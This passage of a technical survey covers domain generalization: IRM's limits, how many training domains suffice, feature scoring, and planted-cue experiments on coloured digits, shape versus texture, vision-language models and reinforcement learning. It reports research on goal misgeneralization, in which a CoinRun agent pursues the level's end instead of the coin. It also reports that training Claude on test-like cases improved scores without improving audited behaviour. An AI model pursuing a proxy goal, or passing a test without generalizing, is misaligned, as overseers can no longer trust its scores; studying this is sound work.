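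Suppose there are two environmental features, each with variance 1. Among positive examples, they average 3 and 1 in domain A, and 1 and 3 in domain B. Among negative examples, the averages have the opposite sign. Each feature's relationship to the label differs between the domains, so neither passes the stability test alone. But their sum averages 4 for positives in both domains and −4 for negatives, so it passes. Suppose there is also an invariant feature with variance 1 that averages 1 for positives and −1 for negatives. If the labels are equally common, predicting the label from this feature alone gives a 16% error rate, compared with 0.2% from the sum. IRM minimizes the error among the predictors that pass, so it uses both the invariant feature and the sum, but relies mostly on the sum. In a new domain where both environmental averages change sign, its predictions are wrong about 99%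 of the time.

A third training domain in which both features average 3 would show that their sum is unstable, because the sum would average 6 there. Each new domain rules out one more direction in which environmental features could combine. This requirement is milder than that of Arjovsky and colleagues, in which the number of domains depends on the dimension of the whole input. According to the paper, however, complex data are still likely to have far more environmental features than domains.

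For nonlinear networks, having many training domains does not guarantee that IRM finds only the invariant features. The proof constructs an extractor that returns only the invariant features for inputs that resemble the training data, and all the features for everything else. With 100 environmental features, it can differ from the ideal extractor on fewer than four in a million training inputs, which barely changes the IRM penalty. In a domain far enough from the training domains, a model using this extractor makes nearly the same predictions as one trained in the ordinary way. If the environmental correlations there reverse strongly enough, the model can be wrong more than 97% of the time.

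Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, object that this construction needs domains that barely overlap, so that the extractor can in effect memorize them. They find a failure in a simpler setting, a variant of the coloured-digit task. Shape agrees with the label in 90% of cases in every domain, while colour agrees in 80% and 75% of cases in the training domains and 10% in the new one. The full version of IRM uses only shape. The practical version, which replaces the constraint with a penalty on a single derivative, relies on colour even more than ordinary training does. Its loss in the new domain (half the squared error, with labels of 1 and −1) is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.18 for full IRM.

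The faulty predictor has zero penalty because the penalty measures only the overall scale of the predictions. The predictor is slightly too confident when the two cues agree and not confident enough when they disagree, and these mistakes cancel in each domain. The practical method selects the same predictor no matter how many domains one adds in which colour agrees with the label more than 72% of the time. Adding domains in which colour is close to useless on average would help.

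The harm in this example is limited, because all three predictors still follow shape when the cues conflict. They get 90% of the labels right in the new domain and differ only in confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained ordinary networks on coloured digits with these settings, practical IRM and ordinary training had about the same loss in the new domain. The gap became clearer when the network processed digit and colour separately.

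Full IRM can also choose a predictor that fails in a new domain, even when it has found every invariant predictor. In another example, X₁ and X₂ each take the values −1, 0 and 1, and each has the same relationship to the label in every domain. But X₂ is 0 more often in some domains than in others, and a 0 carries no information about the label. If X₂ is rarely 0 in the training domains, it gives a lower training loss than X₁, so IRM selects it. In a new domain where X₂ is almost always 0, the resulting predictor is hardly better than none. Requiring the representation and the label to have the same joint distribution in every domain would exclude X₂, but no representation can meet that requirement when label frequencies differ between domains.

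Whether a few domains are enough also depends on how the domains are related. Kamath and colleagues prove that two domains almost always suffice to identify the representations that are invariant across all the domains, provided that there are finitely many possible inputs and labels and that an analytic function (a particularly smooth kind of formula) generates every domain's probabilities from a few parameters. If the probabilities merely change continuously, even infinitely many training domains may not be enough. These results assume exact probabilities. Frequencies in samples are always slightly off, which usually destroys exact invariance. In one calculation, with errors of at most half a percentage point in the frequencies, the practical version of IRM with its penalty strictly enforced could do no better than always predicting 0.

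### How many domains any method needs

In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) suppose that the training domains are a random sample from some large family, such as all the hospitals in a country. They ask how many training domains it takes to find a classifier whose error is at most τ in nearly all the others. They assume only that one of the available classifiers has an error below τ − α in every domain, where α is a small margin. Their analysis does not use causes or invariant features.

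Checking even one classifier chosen in advance takes many domains. If it fails in 5% of hospitals, a random sample of five hospitals will include none of those where it fails 77% of the time. Bringing that chance below 5% takes 59 hospitals. Choosing among many classifiers takes more, because some may do well in the sampled hospitals by luck.

The domain shattering dimension measures this extra difficulty. A set of domains is shattered if, for every way of dividing it into two groups, some available classifier has an error below τ − α in every domain of one group and above τ in every domain of the other. The dimension, d, is the size of the largest such set. If d is large, good results in some domains are weak evidence of good results in the rest. With n training domains, choosing the classifier with the lowest error in its worst training domain limits the share of domains where its error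 exceeds τ to d/n, up to constants and logarithmic factors. Dwork and colleagues prove a nearly matching lower bound, but only after adding a few domains to the family and lowering the threshold slightly.

The dimension is at most about log(1/α) times the VC dimension, the standard measure of how many patterns a set of classifiers can fit. It can be much smaller than this bound, and is 1 if all the domains are sufficiently alike, even for a very flexible set of classifiers. But ordinary training can still select a classifier that does poorly in many domains. Suppose one classifier has 30% error in every domain, while another has no error in half the domains and 50% error in the rest. Ordinary training selects the second because its average error is 25%, though it does no better than guessing in half the domains. The guarantee also depends on random sampling, so it does not cover a kind of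 hospital that the family leaves out.

In *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) argue that methods built for many domains can do harm when there are few. Success on new domains requires a representation that keeps all the information in the input about the causal factors, and a method that forces representations to match across domains can discard some of it. A small number of domains is not enough to verify the conditions that would guarantee success, such as training domains that cover every combination of causal and spurious factors. They therefore recommend matching only part of the representation, and they suggest that averaging several models works well because it tends to preserve information about the causal factors.

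### When a few labels from the new domain help

A researcher can use a few labelled examples from the new domain to choose among the candidate feature sets. Kostin and colleagues calculate how many examples this takes in linear regression. For each candidate set, they train a model on plentiful data from the old domain. The margin, Δ, is a candidate's expected squared error in the new domain minus that of the best candidate.

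With two candidates, the number of labelled examples needed is proportional to 1/Δ. Below some constant divided by Δ, any learning method has cases where, with at least some fixed probability, its error exceeds the best achievable by Δ/8 or more, even with unlimited data from the old domain. Above that number, a suitable procedure does as well as the better candidate, provided that candidate is close to the best linear model for the new domain, or at least much closer than the other. With more candidates, the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. There is also a minimum sample size roughly proportional to the number of features.

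Picking the candidate with the lowest error on the new examples may require about 1/Δ² examples. Ignoring constants, a margin of 0.01 would then require 10,000 examples instead of 100. The more efficient procedure first fits a regression to half of the new examples and discards every candidate whose predictions are too far from the regression's. If no candidates remain, it returns the regression, which protects against cases where all the old models are bad. Otherwise, it uses the other half of the examples to combine the remaining candidates, discards any that are far from the combination, and repeats.

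In the skin-cancer example, the margin Δ between the model with all four features and the best stable model is |t²/9 − 1/6|. At t = 3 the margin is 0.83, and we can distinguish the models with a handful of examples. At t = 1.3 it is 0.02, so 1/Δ is about 47. Choosing the wrong model then does little harm, but knowing which features are stable also brings little benefit.

Simulations showed the same pattern. With four labelled examples, the procedure did worse than the best stable model at medium shifts, and it did worse the more candidate feature sets it started with. With eight examples, it came closer. At large shifts, it matched the best stable model with only four examples, even when it started from all 16 possible feature sets and so used no causal knowledge. Knowing the causal graph was most useful at medium shifts, which were large enough to harm performance but too small for a few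 examples to reveal.

### Scoring necessity and sufficiency

A feature's stability does not show whether the classifier needs it. A background pattern from the way every laboratory processes its images may be perfectly stable but irrelevant. In *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification*, Cheng and Li (2026) propose scoring each part of a representation by how changing it affects the predictions.

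They divide the representation into a few segments and keep the trained classifier fixed. To measure necessity, they replace one segment with the same segment from a random training example and count how often the prediction stays correct. If it rarely does, the segment is necessary. To measure sufficiency, they keep that segment and replace all the others, and the segment is sufficient if the prediction usually stays correct. A segment's score uses its worst result in any training domain, so it cannot rank highly by working in only one of them. They then retrain the classifier on the best few segments. An optional third term in the score rewards segments whose replacement leaves the prediction unchanged, which seems to work against the necessity term.

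Cheng and Li tested the method on altered handwritten digits. They trained on clean, noisy, blurred and low-contrast images and tested on rotated, inverted, thickened and thinned ones. With three segments kept, the method averaged 87.4% accuracy on the new domains, compared with 57.9% for ordinary training and 72.2% for IRM. The largest gain was on inverted digits, from 9.8% with ordinary training to 85.4%. On PACS, a benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the method averaged 91.4%, compared with 83.5% for ordinary training, and it came first in five of the six combinations of training and test domains.

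The scores make sense only if a segment represents the same thing in every domain. Mixing the segments and undoing the mixing inside the classifier leaves every prediction unchanged but can change all the scores. Any claim about a network's features faces this problem. Cheng and Li try to fix the meaning of each segment by training a generator that rebuilds the image from the segments, or by using a pretrained network. Their theorem that causal segments score higher than spurious ones assumes that the representation already keeps causal and spurious information mostly in separate segments. It also assumes that the causal factors completely determine the label.

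In the original coloured-digit task, shape determines the label only 75% of the time, so the theorem does not apply. Suppose a network has one segment for colour and one for shape, and its classifier follows colour. Replacing the colour segment reduces accuracy to 50%, while keeping only that segment leaves accuracy at 90% in domain A and 80% in domain B. Replacing the shape segment does not change accuracy, and keeping only that segment gives 50%. Colour therefore scores higher than shape on both necessity and sufficiency in both training domains, so a method that kept only the best segment would discard shape.

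## Experiments with planted cues

The theorems and counterexamples concern the best predictor under some condition, but training may produce a different one. To see what networks learn, researchers plant a cue. They decide how often it accompanies the right answer, train a network, and then break the link. Because they control the cue, they know what the network should have learned.

### Coloured digits

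The best-known experiment of this kind is Colored MNIST, the coloured-digit task that supplied the earlier example of shape and colour. Arjovsky and colleagues gave handwritten digits from 0 to 4 one label and digits from 5 to 9 the other, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, which limits shape to 75% accuracy. They coloured the images red or green so that colour matched the label at the rates in that example, including only 10% in the test domain. These are the average accuracies of small networks over ten runs:

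| Method | Training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule using shape alone | 75% | 75% |

Ordinary training produced a network that relies mostly on colour. It scored above 85% in training, the most any rule can achieve on fresh images from those domains, so it must also have memorized some of the flipped labels. IRM closed about nine-tenths of the gap between the ordinary network and the greyscale one, even though nobody specified which cue to drop. The IRM network still relied somewhat on colour. The relationship between its output and the label differed between domains, especially for extreme outputs, where Arjovsky and colleagues suspect there were too few examples to estimate it well.

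Colour also fails the class-conditional check here, and shape passes it, so a method based on that condition could in principle do equally well, as Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge. The task therefore does not show that predictive invariance is the best condition to enforce.

IRM's success also depends on how the researcher sets up the domains. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) describes a version with two colours per label. One set-up had four training domains, each with a fixed colour for each label. Another had two domains, one mixing each label's colours 60:40 and the other 40:60. IRM did no better than ordinary training in either set-up, while a greyscale model worked perfectly. Kamath and colleagues swapped the roles of the cues, so that colour had the constant link to the label instead of the digit. This made the failure they had predicted for the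 practical version of IRM easier to see.

A test domain covers only one possible shift. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) instead estimates the largest error a classifier could make in any domain that fits the training data and a given causal graph. The graph specifies which mechanisms may change. The paper's algorithm represents the mechanisms with neural networks, keeps the fixed ones as they were in training, and adjusts the rest to maximize the classifier's error.

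For the coloured digits, only the assignment of colours could change. The worst-case error was about 0.95 for ordinary training and 0.90 for group distributionally robust optimization, which minimizes the error in the worst training group. It was 0.65 for IRM, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from random guessing, and 0.25 for a greyscale model.

This is much worse than IRM's 33% error in the original test domain, and a more extreme version of the same shift does not explain the difference. If colour depends only on the label, a classifier's accuracy changes linearly with the share of images whose colour matches the label. Extrapolating from the original results to the case where colour never matches gives an error of about 34% for IRM and 92% for ordinary training, the latter close to the estimate of 0.95. The IRM model that Jalaldoust and colleagues tested therefore probably relied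 on colour much more than the original did.

They also trained on the worst cases, using a method that finds the worst domain for the current classifier, adds data from it to the training set, retrains, and repeats. The first such domain paired green with one label, and the classifier learned to use colour. The next paired red with that label. Trained on both, the classifier stopped using colour and reached a worst-case error of about 0.25, the lowest possible. But the method needs a causal graph that identifies colour as what may change. IRM works without this information, so the two results are not directly comparable.

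In *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) strengthened a planted cue in traffic photographs by raising the share of trucks that were white in steps from 75% to 90%. From the lowest share to the highest, the detector's accuracy on trucks rose by 4.2% on test data with the same bias but fell by 21% on the original test data, so testing only on the biased data would have made the detector appear to improve.

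### Shape and texture

Researchers can reassign an object's shape or texture in a photograph, though not in the real object. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made images that combine the shape of one category with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They used style transfer, an algorithm that redraws one image with the fine visual patterns of another. From 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures, in 16 categories, they made 1,280 "cue-conflict" images. They showed the images to people and to four convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the standard design for image recognition. The networks were trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs.

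The score counts only the answers that match one of the two categories. People chose the shape category in 95.9% of these answers. ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, chose it in 22.1%, and the other three networks in 17.2% to 42.9%.

Geirhos and colleagues then removed the link between texture and category from the training data by redrawing every ImageNet photograph in the style of a random painting. A ResNet-50 trained on the redrawn images chose shape in 81% of its cue-conflict answers. The ordinary and redrawn images also serve as two domains. These are the percentages of images for which the right category was among the network's five best guesses:

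| Training images | Tested on ordinary photographs | Tested on redrawn images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 92.9% | 16.4% |
| Redrawn images | 82.6% | 79.0% |

The features learned from redrawn images worked about equally well in both domains, but on ordinary photographs they were ten points less accurate than features learned from such photographs. Another experiment suggests that ordinary training favours local patterns because they are often enough to classify a photograph. A network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the shape of most objects, scored 70.0% on ordinary photographs. When trained and tested on redrawn images, it scored 10.0%.

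Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the conclusion that CNNs rely mainly on texture. They object that the textures in the cue-conflict images also contain colours and pieces of outline, and that they fill the background as well as the object. Participants also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to choose shape. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) supports the objection about the background. In its experiments, ResNet-50's measured preference for texture rose linearly as texture was gradually restored to a white background.

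Instead of making cues compete, Burgert and colleagues suppressed them one at a time in 800 ordinary photographs. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each photograph into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6-by-6 grid also disrupted local shape, such as the outlines of parts. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. The table shows how much of the original accuracy remained:

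| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP, trained on images and captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy when local shape was disrupted than when texture was reduced. Modern training more than doubled the accuracy that the same architecture kept when local shape was disrupted. The pattern also depends on the task. Compared with networks trained on everyday photographs, networks trained on medical images lost more performance when colour was removed, and networks trained on aerial and satellite images lost more when texture was reduced.

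The two designs can give different results because they measure different things. Cue conflict shows which cue the network follows when two cues point to different answers, while suppression shows how much accuracy the network loses when one cue is missing and the others still point to the right answer.

Suppose every photograph provides shape evidence with strength 2, 60% also provide texture evidence with strength 3, and the network chooses the category with the most evidence. When shape and texture conflict, the network always follows texture. But suppressing texture in ordinary photographs does not reduce accuracy, because shape still gives the right answer. Suppressing shape does, because the network has to guess on the 40% of photographs without texture evidence. Suppression is therefore more informative about a new domain where textures are missing, and cue conflict is more informative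 about one where they are misleading.

Suppression results also depend on how much useful information each edit destroys. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, a smoothing filter almost identical to theirs left about half of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. But these percentages are not on a common scale. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that moving an image sideways by five pixels greatly reduces the shape measures, although the object is just as recognizable.

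Jiang and colleagues propose a common scale. They describe each image with a fixed set of hand-designed features that record detail at several sizes, then find the directions that best separate the categories in unedited images. In this space they calculate J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by an edit is

SDI = 1 − J(edited images) / J(original images)

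where SDI stands for Semantic Degradation Index. An SDI of 0 means the categories are as well separated as before. They compared blurring, which reduces texture, with warping, which disrupts shape. At similar values of the SDI, all five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from blurring, which suggests that they rely more on texture.

Jiang and colleagues got a different result partly because they matched the damage and partly because they used different edits. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the kind of blur Jiang and colleagues used damages shape more than Burgert and colleagues' smoothing filter does, while warping avoids the artificial edges that shuffling creates. In a pilot study with one fixed setting for each edit, four of the five CNNs already lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping. ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy after blurring and 72% after warping. The SDI also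 depends on the hand-designed features. These experiments therefore do not establish a ranking of shape and texture that holds for every way of suppressing them.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticize the cue-conflict score because it is a ratio. A network that recognizes the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that recognizes them in 80% and 20%. Many of the images are also hard to recognize. When CNNs could choose from all the ImageNet categories, their top answer matched the shape in 4% of images and the texture in 21%.

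Kim and colleagues instead present each cue separately. They collected 6,000 images from ten categories that people recognize mainly by shape, such as clocks, and ten that people recognize mainly by texture, such as strawberries. A network's sensitivity to a cue is the average of 1/r, where r is the position of the correct category in its ranked list of answers. Texture accounted for 0.49 of ResNet-50's combined sensitivity, compared with a texture score of 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. But they selected images in which both cues were easy for people and models to recognize, so the near-even split may partly reflect that selection.

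Measuring sensitivity to each cue separately avoids mistaking a higher shape score for better shape recognition. When Kim and colleagues stored networks' numbers with less and less precision, the cue-conflict score moved towards shape, but sensitivity to both cues fell on their own benchmark, which measures each separately.

### The coin at the end of the level

A game-playing agent provides more evidence than a classifier because researchers can watch where it goes. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left, must avoid enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved it to random places, the agent still crossed the levels competently but usually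 went past the coin to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in the new domain but pursues the wrong goal.

The training levels had many different layouts, but reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end always earned the same reward, so comparing the levels could not have shown which one mattered. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

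A small amount of variation in training does not always stop an agent from relying on a cue. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent had to find cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in a region at the upper right. The agent kept relying on location until this region was quite large, even though location was no longer a perfect guide.

The success rate alone can hide the problem, because an agent that runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of cases. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the trained agent's small advantage may come only from avoiding monsters and lava better.

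Langosco and colleagues ran further tests to find out which cue their agent used. The agent had an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward. In 950 images from different stages of the levels, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and showing a coin made no clear difference. To test whether the agent had learned to go right or to go to the wall at the end, they made the wall permeable. The agent went through and continued right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, but the critic's estimate typically peaked just before the wall, so the actor and critic had learned different cues from the same training.

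In another maze, the target in training was a yellow diagonal line. Langosco and colleagues then gave the agent a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and it went to the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in the training indicated whether colour or shape was the intended feature, so choosing the gem was a mistake only if the designers wanted lines.

### Spurious cues in vision-language models

Researchers usually cannot control which cues appear in training when models learn from enormous collections of images and text. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested models that answer questions about pictures. They instead started with a model's mistakes, then planted the suspected cues in new images. For example, an umbrella might lead such a model to say that it is raining when the sun is visibly shining.

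Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time, 55,911 multiple-choice questions and collected its 11,225 errors. GPT-4o flagged 1,717 of these errors as possibly caused by misleading cues, and human reviewers accepted 194 of them. For each of the 194, the researchers generated ten images with the cue and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. They kept the 124 questions on which at least one of three models scored at least 30 percentage points lower with the cue than without it.

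This last filter can let through cues that have no effect. With ten images of each kind, 30 points is a difference of three answers. If a model had a 50% chance of answering correctly with or without the cue, a difference this large would appear by chance about 13% of the time. With three such models making independent errors, at least one would show such a difference about a third of the time.

The best of the 15 models tested scored 37.9% on the 124 original questions, below the 40.7% expected from random guessing. The best score on the generated images with misleading cues was 51.5%. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the models scored between 64% and 85%. Comparing the 124 questions with the ordinary ones probably exaggerates the effect of the cues, because the 124 were drawn from those GPT-4o got wrong and may be harder for other reasons. The generated images without the cue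 would be a fairer comparison.

Warning models about misleading cues helped somewhat. GPT-4o's accuracy on the original questions rose from 16.1% to 41.9% when it was prompted to describe possible spurious features and answer without using them.

Yang and colleagues then tested whether training on some cues carries over to others. They divided the questions by type of cue, so that the test contained only cues absent from the extra training, and repeated the experiment with five different splits. These are the results for one of the two models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

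| Extra training | Original questions with unseen cues | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 34.4% | 79.8% |
| Original questions with other cues | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated images with other cues | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated images and ordinary questions | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Training on generated images thus carried over to unseen cues but reduced accuracy on ordinary questions by 14 points. The accuracy of the other model, Llama 3.2 11B, also rose on unseen cues, from 41.6% to 80.0%, and fell on ordinary questions, from 73.4% to 56.8%.

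Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general skill of attending to the whole scene, and that they normally get some of their accuracy from shortcuts. The training may also have taught them a new shortcut. The generated images all contain a conspicuous cue that points to a wrong answer, so a model could do well by rejecting the most obvious answer. This rule would carry over to unseen cues but fail on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. Including images in which the same cues point to the correct answer, such as people with umbrellas in the rain, could distinguish these explanations.

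### Training on examples or on principles

Training a language model on examples to change its behaviour can also fail to carry over to new situations. Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this with older versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. One of their tests measured misbehaviour in fictional dilemmas. Training on cases that resembled the test improved the model's score but not its results in separate behavioural audits.

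Less direct training worked better. When the researchers trained the model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to act and why.

If the training cases closely resemble the test, a good score could mean that the model has learned to behave well in general or only how to respond to that type of case. As in CoinRun, researchers have to change the situation to tell which it has learned. But stories, advice and near-copies of the test differ in many ways besides whether they teach principles, so comparing them can show which kind of training carries over better but not which features the model learned.

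### When the experimenter chooses the shift

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew or suspected which cue was unreliable and chose a shift under which it would no longer work. If the model fails, they have a good idea why. If it succeeds, they have ruled out strong dependence on that cue but not on others. For example, an agent that finds the coin anywhere in the level may still rely on its colour and fail if the coin is blue.

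How serious the problem looks also depends on the shift chosen, and a mild enough shift can make a classifier that uses an unstable feature look reliable. In one simulation by Jalaldoust and colleagues, such a classifier was wrong in 1% and 4% of cases in the training domains and 49% in a new domain. A search for the worst domain compatible with the same training data and causal graph found one where the classifier was wrong about 90% of the time.

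An unstable cue can still be worth using if the shift is mild, as with the unstable symptom in the skin-cancer example. By the earlier straight-line calculation, the ordinary Colored MNIST network is more accurate than the greyscale one wherever colour matches the label in more than about 70% of cases. The experimenters chose a test domain with 10% agreement to expose the reliance on colour, not to reflect how common such domains are.

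Planted cues are also unusually easy to isolate. Removing colour leaves the digit's shape intact, and in Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, researchers can swap the background without changing the bird. Shape and texture are much harder to separate, even when researchers know they want to compare those two cues. If nobody knows what the misleading cue is, there is no obvious way to remove it or to choose a domain where it stops working. Researchers then have to rely on whatever differences exist between their sources of data, and as CoinRun shows, even 100,000 varied levels may not include a difference that would expose the cue.

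## Features inside trained image classifiers

In the planted-cue experiments, researchers mostly used a network's predictions to infer what it had learned. They can also measure the representation directly, checking whether it still separates the classes in a new domain and whether it can be used to identify which domain an image came from. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* makes both measurements on the same networks, so stability and error can be compared directly.

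### Splitting the error on a new domain

The method freezes the feature extractor after training and puts different linear classifiers on top of it. The representation is the output of the last hidden layer. Four error rates then locate the fault:

1. The trained network's error on the training domains.
2. The lowest error that any linear classifier can reach on the new domains.
3. The error on the new domains of the one linear classifier that does best on the training and new domains combined.
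4. The trained network's own error on the new domains.

The first error rate and the three successive increases measure the four faults described earlier. Suppose the rates are 2%, 10%, 15% and 30%. A poor fit to the training domains then accounts for 2 points of the final error. Another 8 points arise because the representation does not separate the classes in the new domains, 5 because no single classifier suits all the domains, and 15 because training produced the wrong classifier. Measuring the second and third rates requires labels from the new domains, so this breakdown can diagnose a failure but cannot be used to predict one.

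To measure invariance, the researchers train another linear classifier to predict the domain from the representation. Domain distinguishability is this classifier's accuracy minus the accuracy of guessing. With three equally common domains, a classifier that is right 90% of the time scores 90 − 33 = 57 points. A score of 0 means that no linear classifier can tell the domains apart, though a more complex classifier may still detect differences between them.

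The paper computes this score for the training domains alone, for the training and new domains together, and for both sets of domains within each class. The class-by-class score detects a case that the other two miss. The tumour images from one hospital could have the same features as the healthy images from another, and vice versa. The hospitals would then look identical overall, but a classifier trained on one would be wrong about every image from the other.

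If a network makes no mistakes in training, class-conditional invariance across all domains, including new ones, guarantees that it also classifies images from the new domains correctly, because new images of each class fall where the classifier already gives the right answer. But training methods use data only from the training domains, so they can enforce invariance only there.

### Coloured digits and tumour images

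The first dataset is a variant of the coloured-digit task, with three digits and five domains of about 1,200 images each. In each domain, every digit has its own random "colour", a list of 50 numbers instead of the usual three. Colour identifies the digit perfectly within a domain, but each digit's colour changes between domains, so only shape identifies the digit in the same way across all five.

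All the methods, including ordinary training, made the training domains indistinguishable from one another. The new domains were still easy to tell apart from the training domains, and error on the new domains was usually above 80%, worse than guessing among three digits. The classes were still separable within each domain. The networks had aligned the training domains' colour codes with one another, but the new codes ended up elsewhere in the representation.

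One method avoided this pattern by adding a penalty on the statistical dependence between the representation and the domain. With the penalty's weight close to 1, the new domains also became indistinguishable from the training domains, and the error fell to 9%, the same as in training. A heavier penalty made the representation collapse, so the network could not fit even the training domains. With a weight of 0.1, the error stayed above 70% and barely changed during training, although its causes did. At first the network fitted the training domains poorly, and later the error came mainly from the other three faults.

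The second dataset, Camelyon17, contains 450,000 small images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to identify which ones contain tumour tissue. The researchers used images from three hospitals for training, one for validation and one for testing. Images with tumour tissue are equally common in the data from all five hospitals, so differences in label frequency cannot explain the results.

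Here invariance did extend to the validation hospital, which was about as hard to distinguish from the training hospitals as they were from one another. But distinguishability did not correlate with error. In the networks that did well, the largest part of the remaining error came from failing to separate tumour from healthy tissue in the new hospital. Accuracy in the validation hospital was also essentially uncorrelated with accuracy in the test hospital.

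The course of training suggests that invariance may have made the classes harder to separate. In the first few passes through the data, a linear classifier could easily identify the hospital from the representations, and most of the error in the test hospital came from the choice of final classifier. The hospitals' representations then became more alike, even under ordinary training, which does not penalize differences between them. After that, the error due to inseparable classes, which no change to the final classifier can fix, varied widely.

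The researchers therefore tried an extractor that could not become more invariant, because they froze it. They took a ResNet-50 that had learned from ImageNet photographs without using labels, and trained only a linear classifier on top. These are the error rates in the two new hospitals:

| Features | Training method | Validation hospital | Test hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | Ordinary | 16.4% | 28.7% |
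| Frozen, pretrained | Ordinary | 13.8% | 7.7% |
| Frozen, pretrained | Ordinary, no penalty on large weights | 9.7% | 7.0% |
| Frozen, pretrained | Penalty on overconfident outputs | 11.1% | 7.0% |
| Frozen, pretrained | Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) | 14.0% | 7.8% |
| Frozen, pretrained | IRM | 14.7% | 8.1% |
| Frozen, pretrained | Estimated minimum for a shared classifier | 12.3% | 6.2% |

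The frozen features cut the error in the test hospital by about three-quarters, although they clearly revealed which hospital an image came from. IRM did slightly worse than ordinary training on the same features. Two results for the validation hospital are below the estimated minimum error because the researchers estimated it with logistic regression, which does not always find the classifier with the fewest errors.

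The comparison does not isolate the effect of invariance, because the frozen extractor was pretrained on over a million photographs and the networks trained from scratch appear to have used a different architecture, DenseNet-121. The researchers say the causal link between invariance and poor representations is "not clear".

Their broader conclusion, that invariance is neither necessary nor sufficient for generalization, does not depend on that link. The frozen features generalized well without invariance. In the coloured-digit example, invariance held across the training domains but generalization failed outside them, so that kind of invariance is not sufficient. Rejecting every representation that revealed the hospital would have discarded the best one for Camelyon17.

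### How much invariance helps

Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, varied the amount of invariance while keeping the design of the network the same. Their network passes the output of a pretrained image transformer to six small sub-networks, called experts, and a router decides how much each one contributes. A penalty pushes the representations of each class to match across pairs of domains. On one split of PACS, with three training domains and one new one, they increased the weight of this penalty and trained a probe to identify the domain within each class:

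| Weight of the penalty | Accuracy of the domain probe | Accuracy on the new domain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.4% | 89.2% |
| 0.001 | 92.5% | 89.2% |
| 0.01 | 89.5% | 91.7% |
| 0.1 | 80.1% | 89.2% |
| 1 | 75.5% | 84.1% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 16.1% |

At the highest penalty weight, the probe identified which of three domains an image came from at little better than chance, so the representation was close to invariant. But the network's accuracy on the seven PACS categories also fell close to chance, a drop far too large to be noise. Accuracy peaked at a weight of 0.01, where the probe still identified the domain nine times out of ten. That peak is only about 2.5 points above the result with no penalty and comes from a single split, so it may be noise.

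Nguyen and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for such a decline. If a method requires exact class-conditional invariance, each additional domain can only rule out representations, so the best remaining one never carries more information about the label than before. They tested this on digits with varying colours and rotations, using CORAL, a method that penalises differences between the means and covariances of the domains' representations. With a weak penalty, accuracy rose from 51% with three training domains to 72% with nine, then fell to 69% with seventeen. With a penalty 500 times as strong, accuracy peaked at 68% and then fell to 60%.

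Adding domains thus helped at first, as expected from the theorems on IRM, but the later decline may have another explanation. The total number of training images was fixed, so each of the seventeen domains contributed fewer images, and CORAL had to match less accurate estimates of each domain's statistics. A stronger penalty would also make those errors more harmful.

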